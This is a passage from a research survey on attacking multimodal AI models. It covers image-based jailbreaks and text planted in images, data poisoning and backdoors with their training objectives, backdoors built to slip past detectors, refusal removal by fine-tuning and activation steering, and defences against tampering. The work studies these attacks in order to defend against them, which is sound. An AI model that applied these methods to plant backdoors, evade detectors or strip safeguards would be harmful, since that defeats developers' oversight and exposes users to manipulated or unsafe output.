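| FOA-Attack | 0 | 92% | 84% | 20% |
| VISTA, questioning Qwen3-VL | 0 | 93% | 81% | 64% |
| VISTA, questioning the target | 121 | 97% | 85% | 70% |

Querying the target added only four to six points, which is within the margin of error for 100 images per model. Nearly all the gain on Claude came from querying some model, and a free one that the attacker ran locally worked almost as well as the target. Doubling the number of queries to 241 raised success by at most two more points.

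Wang, Luo and colleagues say that query attacks on large VLMs are often impractical because of delays and API charges. The delays are real, as AttackVLM took about 20 minutes per image, compared with about nine for VISTA with queries to the target. The charges are a weaker obstacle because the 121 queries cost $0.15 to $0.21 per image, and 800 would cost between $1 and $1.50 at the same prices. AttackVLM's main problem was that its queries yielded so little useful information.

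Providers can also detect query attacks, which send many nearly identical pictures from one account in quick succession. A provider can store a compact fingerprint of each upload and flag a run of close matches. Blacklight, a defence that Li and colleagues published in 2022, was designed to do this. VISTA's queries would be even easier to detect, since they combine the same few prompts with dozens of copies of one picture, each with a different grey square. An attacker can spread the queries over many accounts and a longer period, but this takes time and effort. Providers also have to avoid flagging people who upload successive video frames or several drafts of a design.

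Fingerprinting does little against a pure transfer attack, because the attacker makes all the repeated attempts on their own computer and sends the target one finished image. Published success rates usually allow one image per target, but a real attacker could prepare several and upload each once. Images made from different photographs need not resemble each other. A provider would then have to recognise the perturbation itself, or compare the descriptions that several encoders produce for the same image.

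### Readable text in images

Some attackers need neither gradients nor repeated queries because they write text in the image and rely on the model's ability to read it. FigStep (Gong et al., 2025) jailbreaks models by presenting the request as typed text in an image. An outsider can put text on a poster or web page, like the attackers described earlier who used signs and fake system alerts. The leading ATLAS entries used a related approach, with diagrams and careful wording.

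Putting instructions in an image requires only an image editor and enough skill to word them persuasively. The attacker needs no perturbation budget, because the text is meant to be clearly visible to the model. The attack transfers for the same reason a false description does. Developers train all their models to read, so the models interpret the same words in much the same way. A model that reads better may be easier to attack this way, unless its developer also trains it to treat text in images as information rather than instructions.

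A provider can detect readable text more easily than a hidden perturbation. It can extract the words with character-recognition software and run them through the filters it already uses for typed requests, and a person looking at the image can also read them. Those filters work best on openly harmful requests. They are less useful against a sign with instructions for a shopping agent to choose a particular product, since an ordinary advertisement could contain the same words.

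## Attacks during training: poisoned data and backdoors

An attacker who acts during training can change what the model learns, instead of searching for inputs that fool it later. Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so the model learns something false. A backdoor is behaviour planted in training that appears only when a trigger is present, such as a logo in the corner of a picture. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning data or by training the weights directly. Researchers have studied attacks during training less than attacks during use. Of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues tabulate, only 11 study attacks during training.

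### Five points of entry

| Point of entry | What the attacker supplies | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Web data | Pictures and captions that a developer will download | Control of some web pages, for example by buying their domains; no access to the model |
| Instruction-tuning data | Example questions and answers about pictures | A way to contribute to the dataset; the model's public vision encoder helps |
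| Reused vision encoder | An altered copy of a public encoder | The encoder's weights and a few thousand pictures; no knowledge of the VLMs that will use it |
| Small add-on module | A projector or adapter for an existing model | The existing model's weights, and users who install the module |
| Altered copy of a whole model | A complete model under a name that users trust | All the weights, and an account or name that looks legitimate |

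An attacker who supplies weights does the training and can test the backdoor before uploading it, while one who supplies data leaves the training to the developer and can't check the result. Kapoor and colleagues trace weight poisoning to Kurita and colleagues, who poisoned early language models such as BERT and presented a way to distribute the poisoned weights.

### Poisoned pictures that match their captions

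The crudest poison is a mismatched image and caption, such as a photograph of one politician captioned with another's name, which a person checking the data could spot. *Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao et al., 2024), an early poisoning attack on VLMs, avoids the mismatch.

One of their aims was to make a model mistake Donald Trump for Joe Biden. Each poisoned example starts with a photograph of Biden, x_d, and a text that describes it and names him. The attacker then alters the photograph slightly:

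minimise over x_p: ‖E(x_p) − E(x_o)‖₂, subject to ‖x_p − x_d‖∞ ≤ ε

E is the vision encoder, x_o is a photograph of Trump and x_p is the altered picture. With ε at 8/255, x_p still looks like Biden to a person, but the encoder gives it vectors close to those of a Trump photograph. The model therefore learns to write about Biden when it receives such vectors. Later, someone who uploads an ordinary photograph of Trump, with no trigger added, gets an answer about Biden.

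Xu and colleagues mixed such examples into 3,500 clean picture descriptions and fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on them, with its encoder frozen. With 30 poisoned examples, under 1% of the data, the attack succeeded more than 60% of the time. With 50, or 1.4%, it succeeded over 95% of the time on the Trump task and over 80% on a second task, confusing a car's check-engine light with its low-fuel light. The model's scores on two standard tests hardly changed, so an ordinary evaluation would not have revealed the poison.

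The team also taught models to describe junk food as healthy and video games as good for physical health. The video-game results are harder to interpret because a model trained only on clean data already gave that answer for about half of the test pictures.

In the main experiments, the attacker had access to the target's vision encoder. When Xu and colleagues computed the pictures using other VLMs with different encoders, the attack weakened but generally still worked. It also survived JPEG compression of the training pictures in three of the four tasks. They tested no defence designed specifically against poisoning.

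A training set of 3,500 examples is very small. If success depends on the share of poisoned data, an attacker would need about 5,000 poisoned examples in a set of 350,000, but if the number matters more, 50 might still have a large effect. The experiment doesn't show which matters more. The frozen encoder probably helped the attack too, since an image it encodes close to images of Trump before training is still encoded that way afterwards.

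### Backdoors in instruction-tuning data

To plant a backdoor, training has to teach two behaviours at once:

minimise over θ: λ Σ_clean L(F(x, q; θ), y) + (1 − λ) Σ_poisoned L(F(x*, q*; θ), y*)

Here x* and q* are a picture and question with the trigger in one or both, and y* is the attacker's answer. The first sum keeps the model's answers normal when there is no trigger. The second teaches the model to answer y* when the trigger is present, and λ sets the balance between the two. An attacker who only contributes data doesn't have to run this calculation, because the developer's ordinary training lowers the loss on every example in the set, including the poisoned ones. The number of poisoned examples then sets the balance instead of λ.

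A frozen encoder makes backdoors harder to plant. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024) found in *VL-Trojan* that adding an ordinary trigger to a picture barely changes the vectors a frozen encoder produces, so the trainable layers must learn to give different answers to nearly identical inputs. They used the public encoder to design a trigger that moves the vectors of poisoned pictures away from those of the clean versions and closer to one another, which gives the trainable layers a distinctive pattern to learn. With 116 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 99.82% of the time on OpenFlamingo, an open VLM. The attacker had access only to the encoder and did not control training.

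Someone who contributes poisoned data usually doesn't know what pictures people will later show the model. In *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024) tested whether backdoors still work when those pictures differ in style from the training pictures. They used an image generator to redraw the training pictures in an expressionist or realist style, poisoned 5% of them, and tested OpenFlamingo on ordinary photographs from the standard COCO collection. An attack counted as successful if the model gave one fixed wrong label.

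| Trigger | Trained on expressionist pictures | Trained on realist pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 7.7% | 14.3% |
| Fixed pattern blended over the whole picture | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Low-frequency pattern | 51.5% | 1.0% |
| Slight warping of the picture | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Pattern optimised with the model's gradients | 97.4% | 39.9% |

When the training pictures resembled the test pictures, every tested visual trigger worked at least 76% of the time, though with 10% of the data poisoned. Most triggers in the table therefore depended heavily on that resemblance. The blended pattern didn't, but it covers the whole picture and is easier to notice.

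These failures may make developers look safer than they are, because the whole training set was in the wrong style, whereas a real attacker contributes a small part of a varied collection. The patch still worked well when redrawn pictures made up as much as 90% of the mixture. In a larger test with 350,000 varied examples, poisoning 0.2% of the data (about 700 examples) produced attack success rates of up to 97%.

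Triggers can also be hidden in audio or video. Kapoor and colleagues describe attacks that use background noise to trigger a speech system, and lag or motion blur to trigger a video classifier. Neither system was a large multimodal model. For those models, there is much less evidence about audio and video triggers than about triggers in images and text.

### Backdoors in the weights

An attacker who trains the whole model can aim for subtler changes. Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *BadToken*, assumed a malicious developer who wants to change one word of an answer, or add a sentence to it, and leave the rest alone. For example, a driving assistant might describe a street correctly but report a red light as green. Their objective has three parts:

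minimise over θ: α L_backdoor + (1 − α) L_clean + β L_align

L_backdoor rewards the changed answer when the trigger is present. For word swaps, it also includes triggered pictures to which the swap doesn't apply, so that the model doesn't insert the new word everywhere. L_clean rewards normal answers to clean pictures. L_align keeps the encoder's and projector's representations of those pictures close to those of the original encoder and projector.

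Without L_clean, a model trained to call dogs cats did so on 90% of clean test pictures, which would expose the attack at once. Without L_align, the backdoor still worked, but the captions got much worse. Freezing the encoder during training cut the success rate of the same word swap from 98% to 26%, in line with the difficulty that VL-Trojan described.

With all three parts used on LLaVA-1.5, word swaps succeeded in 97.4% of captions on average and sentence additions in 99.6%. In question answering, the averages were only 65.2% and 28.2%. Yuan and colleagues attribute the low figure for sentence additions to the short answers.

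An attacker can also put the backdoor in the encoder alone. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, Liu and Zhang (2025) started from public encoders pretrained on large sets of unlabelled pictures. They first computed a single faint perturbation, within 8/255, that moves any picture's vectors towards those of a chosen target picture, without changing the encoder. They then fine-tuned the encoder on 5,000 pictures to move the perturbed pictures' vectors the rest of the way, while keeping its output for clean pictures close to the original.

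A VLM built on this encoder describes the target scene whenever the perturbation is present. On LLaVA-1.5, the attack succeeded in 100% of tests on five datasets, where success meant that the caption contained the target's main concept. A universal perturbation on the clean encoder succeeded in only 10 to 53% of tests, so most of the effect came from the altered weights. On eight standard benchmarks, the trigger caused an average relative error of 77.6%, while performance on clean images fell by 1.4 points.

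The backdoor also worked in the larger 13-billion-parameter LLaVA without further training, because that model uses the same encoder. The attackers therefore don't need to know who will download their encoder. But the encoder was kept frozen in these VLMs. A developer who retrains the encoder, as Alibaba did for Qwen2.5-VL, might weaken the backdoor, though the experiments don't show whether it would.

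Add-on modules have received less attention. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Under the Skin* that the encoder in LLaVA-1.6 has about 428 million parameters, while the layers connecting it to the language model have about 70 million. They argue that poisoning the connecting layers takes far fewer resources. That is plausible, but Liu and Zhang needed only about eight hours and 27 GB of GPU memory to alter an encoder, so an encoder's larger size offers little protection. Liu and Zhang also describe earlier attacks that hid a backdoor in the connecting module of BLIP-2, an older VLM, but newer VLMs rarely use that kind of module.

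The main finding of Wang and colleagues concerns a backdoor that someone has already planted in the language model through text. An attacker who has the weights and knows the trigger word can compute a picture for which

P(E(x + δ))_i ≈ emb(trigger)

so that the vector at some position i resembles the trigger word's own. The language model receives both kinds of vector in one sequence, and the picture sets off the backdoor although nobody poisoned any images. A developer who builds a VLM on someone else's language model therefore can't rule out image triggers by checking the picture data and the encoder.

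### How clean data changes the effect of poison

Two results from training on text suggest that developers can't rely on a large amount of clean data to cancel the effect of a little poisoned data. Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that about 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, however much clean data was also used in training. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), which cites that result, reports cases in which clean data makes the poison's effect stronger.

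In Clarke and colleagues' main experiment, a language model told to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers, all for a user with a particular first name. The lists contained no German. When they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, Qwen3-8B, on these lists alone, it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 similar lists, written without the instruction and for other users, the model answered 72% of prompts with that name in German and none of the control prompts in German. Training longer on the poisoned lists alone had no effect, and using twenty times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4% German answers.

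They explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data the task and the name always occur together, so training can't tell which of them calls for German. It attributes the German to the task, which is the more prominent feature. The clean lists have the same task without the name or the German, which leaves the name as the explanation. The share of the behaviour that the model picks up is

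S = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0, when the clean examples are unrelated to the poison, to 1, when they match it apart from the trigger. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists learning from each feature. With the values that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give S of about 3%. Adding 100,000 matching clean examples raises it to about 76%, while unrelated ones leave it at 3%.

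The effect was smaller for a more worrying behaviour. Training on examples of a model gaming its tests, each with a prompt that invited it to do so, raised the rate of misaligned answers under that prompt from 4.3% to 6.7%. Training on a mix of these and clean examples raised it to 15.7%.

Almost all of this evidence comes from small language models trained and tested on text. The one experiment with images used a tiny classifier of handwritten digits. Training on 500 mislabelled digits with a white patch made the patch work on 9.8% of digits from classes the researchers had not poisoned, and adding 9,000 clean digits raised this to 60.5%. One of the study's two language models, Gemma 3, accepts images, but the researchers fine-tuned and tested it only on text. But an attacker's contribution to a visual instruction set normally ends up among many clean examples of the same kind, which is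 the condition that strengthened the poison. If the effect carries over to multimodal models, a developer who tests a suspicious contribution by training on it alone could find nothing wrong.

Clarke and colleagues also trained LoRA adapters of many sizes, all small add-on modules, on Gemma 3. Even the smallest could hold the German backdoor.

### Finding a backdoor in published weights

Open weights let defenders run tests that a hosted service would not allow, and many people can examine the same file. But an attacker can also alter that file and upload it again. Comparing a download's checksum with the developer's will reveal a tampered copy of an official release, but it doesn't help with the many fine-tuned versions, whose weights are supposed to differ from the original.

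DECREE, a detector for vision encoders, searches for a small perturbation that makes all images produce similar vectors. This perturbation is usually much smaller for a backdoored encoder than for a clean one. DECREE divides its size by the largest possible size and flags any encoder that scores below 0.1 as suspicious. It detected an older attack, BadEncoder, on both encoders that Liu and Zhang tested. Their own attack scored 0.220 and 0.498, close to the clean encoders, because they had also trained the encoder to ignore every perturbation except the real trigger. Liu and Zhang knew how DECREE works, and any attacker can learn this too.

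Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *HalluProbe*, look for traces in the whole VLM. Poisoned training tends to make the attacker's target word more likely in general, even without the trigger, but what the model sees in the picture normally hides this. The method adds noise to the picture and exaggerates the effect on the model's score ℓ for each possible next word:

ℓ_probe = (1 + λ) ℓ(noisy picture) − λ ℓ(original picture)

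This encourages the model to describe things that aren't there. Guo and colleagues do this for 100 ordinary pictures, then suppress such mistakes on the same pictures and keep only the words that appeared the first time. The score is the most common word's share of these invented words minus the second most common word's share. If "dog" makes up 30% of them and the next word 6%, the score is 0.24. In a clean model, the top two might have 5% and 4%, for a score of 0.01.

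HalluProbe needs the weights but not the trigger or the training data. Guo and colleagues report over 90% accuracy on six attacks and three open VLMs. All four earlier VLM methods in their comparison need an input that contains the trigger, and three also need the fine-tuning data. Someone who has downloaded an unfamiliar model has neither, unless the developer also released the data, as Ai2 did for Molmo 3.

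The 90% figure has limits because the researchers set the detection threshold using a model they knew to be backdoored, and concentrated on attacks that change the labels of poisoned examples. The method also relies on finding a target word that the language model has come to favour, which may not exist when an attack alters the encoder and leaves the language model untouched. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes detection for language models in general as less mature than detection for vision.

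Even 90% accuracy would be too low for scanning a model-sharing platform. If 10 of 10,000 uploaded models had backdoors, a detector that correctly classified 90% of backdoored models and 90% of clean ones would flag 9 backdoored models and 999 clean ones. Fewer than 1 in 100 flagged models would have a backdoor. Such a detector is more useful for choosing which models to examine further.

A user can also try to remove a backdoor without finding it. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored LLaVA on 1,000 clean examples. The added sentences soon disappeared, but the word swap still worked 90% of the time after five passes through the data. By then the model had also begun to make the swap on 15% of clean pictures. Cleaning the incoming pictures with a diffusion model lowered the average success of word swaps from 93% to 50%. For added sentences, it cut the success of a logo trigger from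 100% to 35%, but a plain patch trigger still worked every time.

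## Attacks after release: changing the model itself

Tampering means changing a released model's weights or internal activations, usually to make it stop refusing or to teach it something its developer left out. The attacker works on their own copy, so they don't need to break into anyone else's system or disguise an image. A perturbation budget doesn't apply, because the attacker can type the request in plain words.

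The usual controls on a hosted model, such as filters, monitoring and withdrawal, don't work on a downloaded copy. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, illustrate the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done this with its open model gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than 3 million times a month.

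A tampered copy of an open-weight model works for as long as someone keeps the file, whereas an attack on a hosted chatbot can stop working overnight. Whoever made the copy can also upload it for others to use, so only one person needs the skill to remove the safeguards. According to Casper and colleagues, people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable safeguards. Users often call these versions "uncensored" or "abliterated", and *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) discusses them in connection with terrorist misuse.

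### How a user can undo safety training

The best-studied method is fine-tuning, in which the attacker trains the model further on examples of the desired behaviour. *Compositional Unalignment* (Lee, Shu and Xiong, 2026) cites several studies in which a small number of examples removed a language model's refusals. Even harmless examples can weaken refusals, as happened when Qwen2-VL received general fine-tuning in the SEA experiments. Refusals are easy to remove because safety training mostly changes when a model declines and leaves its knowledge in place. Teaching a model something new is harder because the attacker needs good examples of it.

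An attacker can also leave the weights alone and alter the model's activations while it runs. Lee and colleagues write this change, known as steering, as

h′ = h + αd

where h is the vector of activations at some point in the model, d is a direction in the same space, and α sets how far to push. If d controls refusal, pushing one way makes the model comply more often, and pushing the other way makes it refuse more often. In Rando and colleagues' experiments on Chameleon, removing such a direction unlocked more requests than a single adversarial image did.

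Whoever runs a model can also edit its output as it is generated. A language model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so changing earlier tokens influences everything that follows. According to Lee and colleagues, Qi and colleagues found in 2025 that safety training changes little beyond the first few tokens of an answer, which helps explain why such edits work as an attack. The attack leaves the model itself unchanged, so it isn't tampering in the strict sense, and some hosted services also allow it.

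Deleting some of the weights, storing them less precisely or merging two models can also weaken safety. Casper and colleagues note that researchers have concentrated on fine-tuning and have not yet properly tested these changes against models built to resist tampering.

Since an answer can fail to refuse and still be useless, studies of tampering also measure how much of the output is coherent.

### A safety score before and after tampering

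Lee and colleagues studied compositional harm, in which a picture and a question are each harmless but become dangerous together. In one example, the picture shows a fire, and a person with very cold hands asks for the warmest spot to put them in. A filter that checks the picture and the words separately would miss the danger, so the model has to infer it.

They first examined how hard it is to score well on SIUO, a benchmark made of such pairs. One existing method, Pragma-VL, has four stages, including reinforcement learning, and uses about 123,000 annotated items. Lee's team instead used another model to write two prompts for each of 700 photographs, one harmless and one dangerous in combination with the picture. They then fine-tuned on the resulting 1,400 examples, with no further stages. A judge model classified the answers as safe or unsafe. For Pragma-VL, the table gives the higher-scoring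 of two versions.

| Model | Added safety training | Safe answers on SIUO | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 26.3% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1,400 examples | 69.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Pragma-VL | 61.1% | 42.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 13.2% | 0.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1,400 examples | 73.7% | 6.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Pragma-VL | 68.9% | 25.0% |

The comparison favours the small set because Lee's team designed it for this kind of harm. The team argues that if one procedure can match the score of another that takes more resources, the score doesn't measure how firmly either has changed the model. They don't claim that their training is better.

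To test that, they tried to undo the training by steering. Standard methods found directions in the model's activations that separated dangerous pairs from harmless ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of up to 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. But removing these directions either left the refusals intact or made the model incoherent. The directions that encoded the danger were therefore not the ones that controlled refusal.

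Their own method, CMaG, looks for the controlling direction. It measures how much more probable a refusal is than compliance, then uses gradients to find the change in activations that would reduce the difference. It needs 80 examples and no training. On the two models, it lowered the safety score by up to 65 points while over 98% of outputs stayed coherent. A 65-point drop would leave either model trained on the 1,400 examples with a score below 10%, lower than the same model scored without the added training. Some of the drop may come from changing the activations in any direction, since a random direction lowered Qwen's score by about 10 points.

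A direction computed on compositional harm also removed refusals of openly harmful text requests, with no loss of coherence. This matters more for misuse than the benchmark result, because an attacker would have little reason to tamper with a model to get the kind of unsafe advice the benchmark tests, such as warming one's hands in a fire. CMaG also worked, though less well, on models with latent adversarial training, a defence that trains a model to behave safely while its activations are under attack.

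A benchmark score therefore describes the model as its developer released it. It doesn't measure how much work an attacker needs to undo the training, which is what matters once the weights are public. Lee and colleagues suggest that tampering can also reveal which training is more durable, but their example is weak. They say the cheaply trained model gave the more dangerous answer to the question about cold hands, but both versions recommended the fire after tampering.

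### When narrow fine-tuning has broad effects

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour on subjects that the new examples never mention. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned Gemma3-4B on 1,500 examples that pair photographs of faces with racist questions and answers. They then tested it on 250 everyday questions about pictures and 150 general text prompts, all unrelated to the subject of the training data.

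A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for misalignment, meaning how harmful the answer was compared with the original model's behaviour. The researchers kept the worst of three answers to each question and averaged the ratings. They fine-tuned the model with LoRA, whose rank determines how many weights are trained.

| Model | Questions about pictures | Text prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.4 | – |
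| Fine-tuned, rank 8 | 39.1 | 1.2 |
| Fine-tuned, rank 128 | 70.7 | 41.2 |

Keeping the worst of three answers raises these figures, although averaging all three gave the same trends.

At rank 8, a text-only safety test would have detected almost no damage to a model whose answers about pictures had become much worse. Gulati and Raval conclude that text-only tests may greatly underestimate the damage to a VLM. Their experiment doesn't establish why, but the training examples all contained pictures, so the model may have misbehaved most on inputs that resembled them. Repeating the experiment with harmful text as the training data would help to test this explanation. Whatever the cause, passing a text benchmark is poor evidence that a fine-tuned VLM is safe with pictures.

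Diluting the harmful examples with harmless ones helped less than one might expect. Gulati and Raval report a rating of 39.12 when only 10% of the examples were harmful. They give the same figure and margin of error for the rank 8 model trained entirely on harmful examples, so one of the two may be a copying error. Further fine-tuning on harmless examples reduced the misalignment more than steering did, but neither removed it completely.

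A company could damage an open model in the same way, without any attacker, by adapting it to its own business with carelessly collected data. Unlike a planted backdoor, this damage needs no trigger, so ordinary customers would encounter it and a test with everyday pictures should find it.

### Image and video generators

Image generators rarely refuse requests in words. Developers usually protect them by filtering prompts, checking finished images with a classifier, and removing some kinds of images from the training data. A user with the weights can delete the filter and the classifier, and can fine-tune the model on the kinds of images the developer removed.

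People have modified open models on a large scale. Modified open diffusion models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to Casper and colleagues. Hawkins and colleagues (2025), whom they cite, found almost 35,000 downloadable variants of image generators on two model-sharing platforms, all built to depict particular real people. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since late 2022. About 96% of the variants depicted women, and many showed signs that their makers intended them for non-consensual intimate images. The download counts don't show how many people used the variants or what they made, but they are far too large to come from only a few specialists.

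Attackers often tamper with a generator to add something the original lacked, such as one person's likeness, which limits what the developer can do in advance. Removing explicit pictures from the training data makes explicit output harder to produce, but no filter can remove the face of a private individual whose photographs the attacker supplies later. Generators also combine things they learned separately, so they may produce a forbidden picture even if the training data contained nothing like it. Casper and colleagues list the general problem, that dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data, among their open questions.

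These findings concern still images, and there is less evidence about open video generators. Developers also lack control over these generators once they are released, since users can modify the weights and remove the filters.

Platforms that host modified models can remove those that break their rules, but they struggle to find them. A platform may hold hundreds of thousands of files, and a model's name or description may not reveal what it is for. Generating test images from every upload would take a lot of computing power, and in many countries generating some kinds of material would be illegal even as a test.

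Tampering also weakens provenance marks, the hidden signals that identify a picture as AI-generated. If the software around the model adds the mark, a user can disable that step. Developers can make the mark harder to remove by training it into the weights, but Casper and colleagues report that it is still difficult to make such marks both robust and unnoticeable. Further fine-tuning may also gradually remove them. The absence of a mark is therefore no evidence that a picture is real, though marks can still identify AI-generated pictures when nobody has tried to remove the marks.

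Other methods compare the weights of two models to determine whether one descends from the other. A platform can use them to trace an uploaded variant to its original, but they don't help a victim or investigator who has only the picture.

### What a remedy has to achieve

Casper and colleagues write that a user can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data. Developers can at most deter attackers by increasing the computing power, skill and training data they need, or the damage that fine-tuning does to the model's other abilities.

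A developer has to weigh that cost against the attacker's alternatives. An attacker has no reason to spend $10,000 breaking one model if an equally capable one without safeguards is free. The cost also has to deter the most capable person willing to share the modified model, because everyone else can then download it. A protection that stops 99% of would-be attackers may therefore fail within days of release.

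Developers can make these attacks harder mainly by training the model to resist tampering or by keeping dangerous knowledge out of its training data.

One form of tamper-resistant training simulates attacks on the weights while the developer is still training them:

minimise over θ: L_use(θ) + λ · average over A of L_harm(A(θ))

Here A(θ) denotes the weights after a simulated attack A, such as a short round of harmful fine-tuning, on the original weights θ. L_harm is high if the altered model helps with dangerous tasks, L_use is the usual loss on useful ones, and λ balances the two. The idea resembles adversarial training against altered images, except that the simulated attacker changes the weights. Both methods prepare the model for only a narrow range of attacks, and a real attacker can choose one outside that range.

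Developers of these methods often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other teams attacked the methods, the best resisted only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because one step usually processes several examples, and 300 steps with 16 examples each would use 4,800. By comparison, the best ordinary methods, with no special resistance, failed within dozens of steps. The methods that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

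Filtering the training data, by contrast, leaves no hidden ability for an attacker to recover. Casper and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which O'Brien and colleagues removed material about biological threats before training. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, but it also discarded many harmless documents. Filtered models have resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning.

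Even that may delay an attacker only briefly, because thousands of steps can take minutes and cost tens of dollars, according to Casper and colleagues. A better obstacle may be the need for accurate data to teach a model a dangerous specialist subject, since people who have such data may not need the model. Casper and colleagues say it is unknown how strong this obstacle is.

| | Tamper-resistant training | Filtering of training data |
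|---|---|---|
| Intended effect | Harmful fine-tuning fails or takes much longer | The model never learns the dangerous subject |
| Best reported resistance | Several hundred steps, in outsiders' tests | Thousands of steps |
| Main cost to the developer | Loss of general knowledge and fluency | Loss of harmless material, and a new training run if the filter fails |
| Main weakness | Attacks unlike the simulated ones | Information that the user supplies or the model looks up |

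O'Brien and colleagues found a last, serious weakness in filtering. A model with no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or paper that contained the answer. An attacker can connect an open model to a search engine and remove any refusals. Human experts search their own subjects better than beginners do, so a filtered model may use such sources badly. However, Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this on large models.

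Results also depend on what the developer filters out and how. Removing a whole scientific field seems to work better than removing a narrow topic. Filtering does little to prevent tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to comply, because a model can learn them from a few examples. One attempt at filtering had no useful effect on gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues say comparisons are hard because developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how much computing power they used to filter it.

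For a multimodal model, the filter has to cover images as well as text, because a laboratory diagram or a scanned page can contain the same information as a removed paragraph. Casper and colleagues list extending filtering to other types of data as an unsolved problem, so the encouraging results on biology may not hold for VLMs.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, applied this kind of filtering to Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the most capable open models. It published the model's weights in November 2026 (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Moonshot had removed cyber-related material from the training corpus and from the reinforcement-learning environments, where a model practises tasks for rewards. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reported that the company's stated aim was to avoid releasing weights that would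 "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of Moonshot's own test of whether models can exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
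| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3, and the released model still solves more than twice as many tasks as K3.

This was a limited trial of filtering. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model uses the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, the base may already have learned much about hacking before Moonshot did the filtering. Moonshot also wanted to keep the model's general coding skills, and finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same understanding as finding it to exploit it. The scores also don't show how easily a user could recover the missing 9.5 points by fine-tuning.

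By Moonshot's own measurements, the cuts met its aim. The released model scored below V4.1-Flash, and Moonshot says it is also behind the best closed models. But it is still a powerful tool for an attacker. The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it matched Mythos 5, a closed model Anthropic released in June 2026, on three simulated computer networks. No open-weight model had reached that level before, though neither model completed the institute's hardest network.

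The model's refusals offer little further protection. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% once the researchers controlled part of its output.

None of these results is evidence about image input. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face lists images and text as inputs, but Moonshot's hacking score concerns software flaws, and the bypass of the model's refusals used only text. Gulati and Raval's results with Gemma are a reason to test images separately, since a model's behaviour with text can be a poor guide to its behaviour with images.

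A large model's size gives it some protection against fine-tuning. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of 35 graphics cards with 80 GB each, and fine-tuning would take considerably more. Few individuals own that much hardware, but companies, governments and criminal groups can rent it. Controlling the model's output requires no training, so it takes no more hardware than running the model.

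### Problems without a solution yet

Casper and colleagues identify 16 open technical problems in making open-weight models safer, which they divide into five areas.

| Area | Open problems |
|---|---|
| Training data | Which harms filtering can prevent; how to extend it to other languages, types of data and larger models; how dangerous abilities emerge from harmless data |
| Training methods | How to make a model's loss of dangerous knowledge survive tampering; how to give it false beliefs about dangerous procedures without side effects; how to stop it from using harmful information it retrieves |
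| Tampering tests | How to build standard tests; which changes represent the worst case; how to choose among the many possible attack settings; how to test thousands of models |
| Staged release | How to prevent attackers from reconstructing hidden parts of a model; how to make partly hidden models fast and cheap; whether special hardware or encryption is practical |
| Tracing models | How to mark a model, work out which model it came from and verify how someone trained it |

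Progress on the first two areas depends on the third, because a developer has to attack a safeguard to learn whether it makes attacks harder. Most developers of leading open models don't report such tests, and the only exception that Casper and colleagues know of is OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss before its release. A weak test can be worse than none if it rewards superficial safeguards. Small choices, such as how fast the model learns during fine-tuning, can decide whether an attack works, so one failed attack doesn't show that the safeguard works. A useful result would be the least computing, data and effort that a determined team needed for a successful attack.

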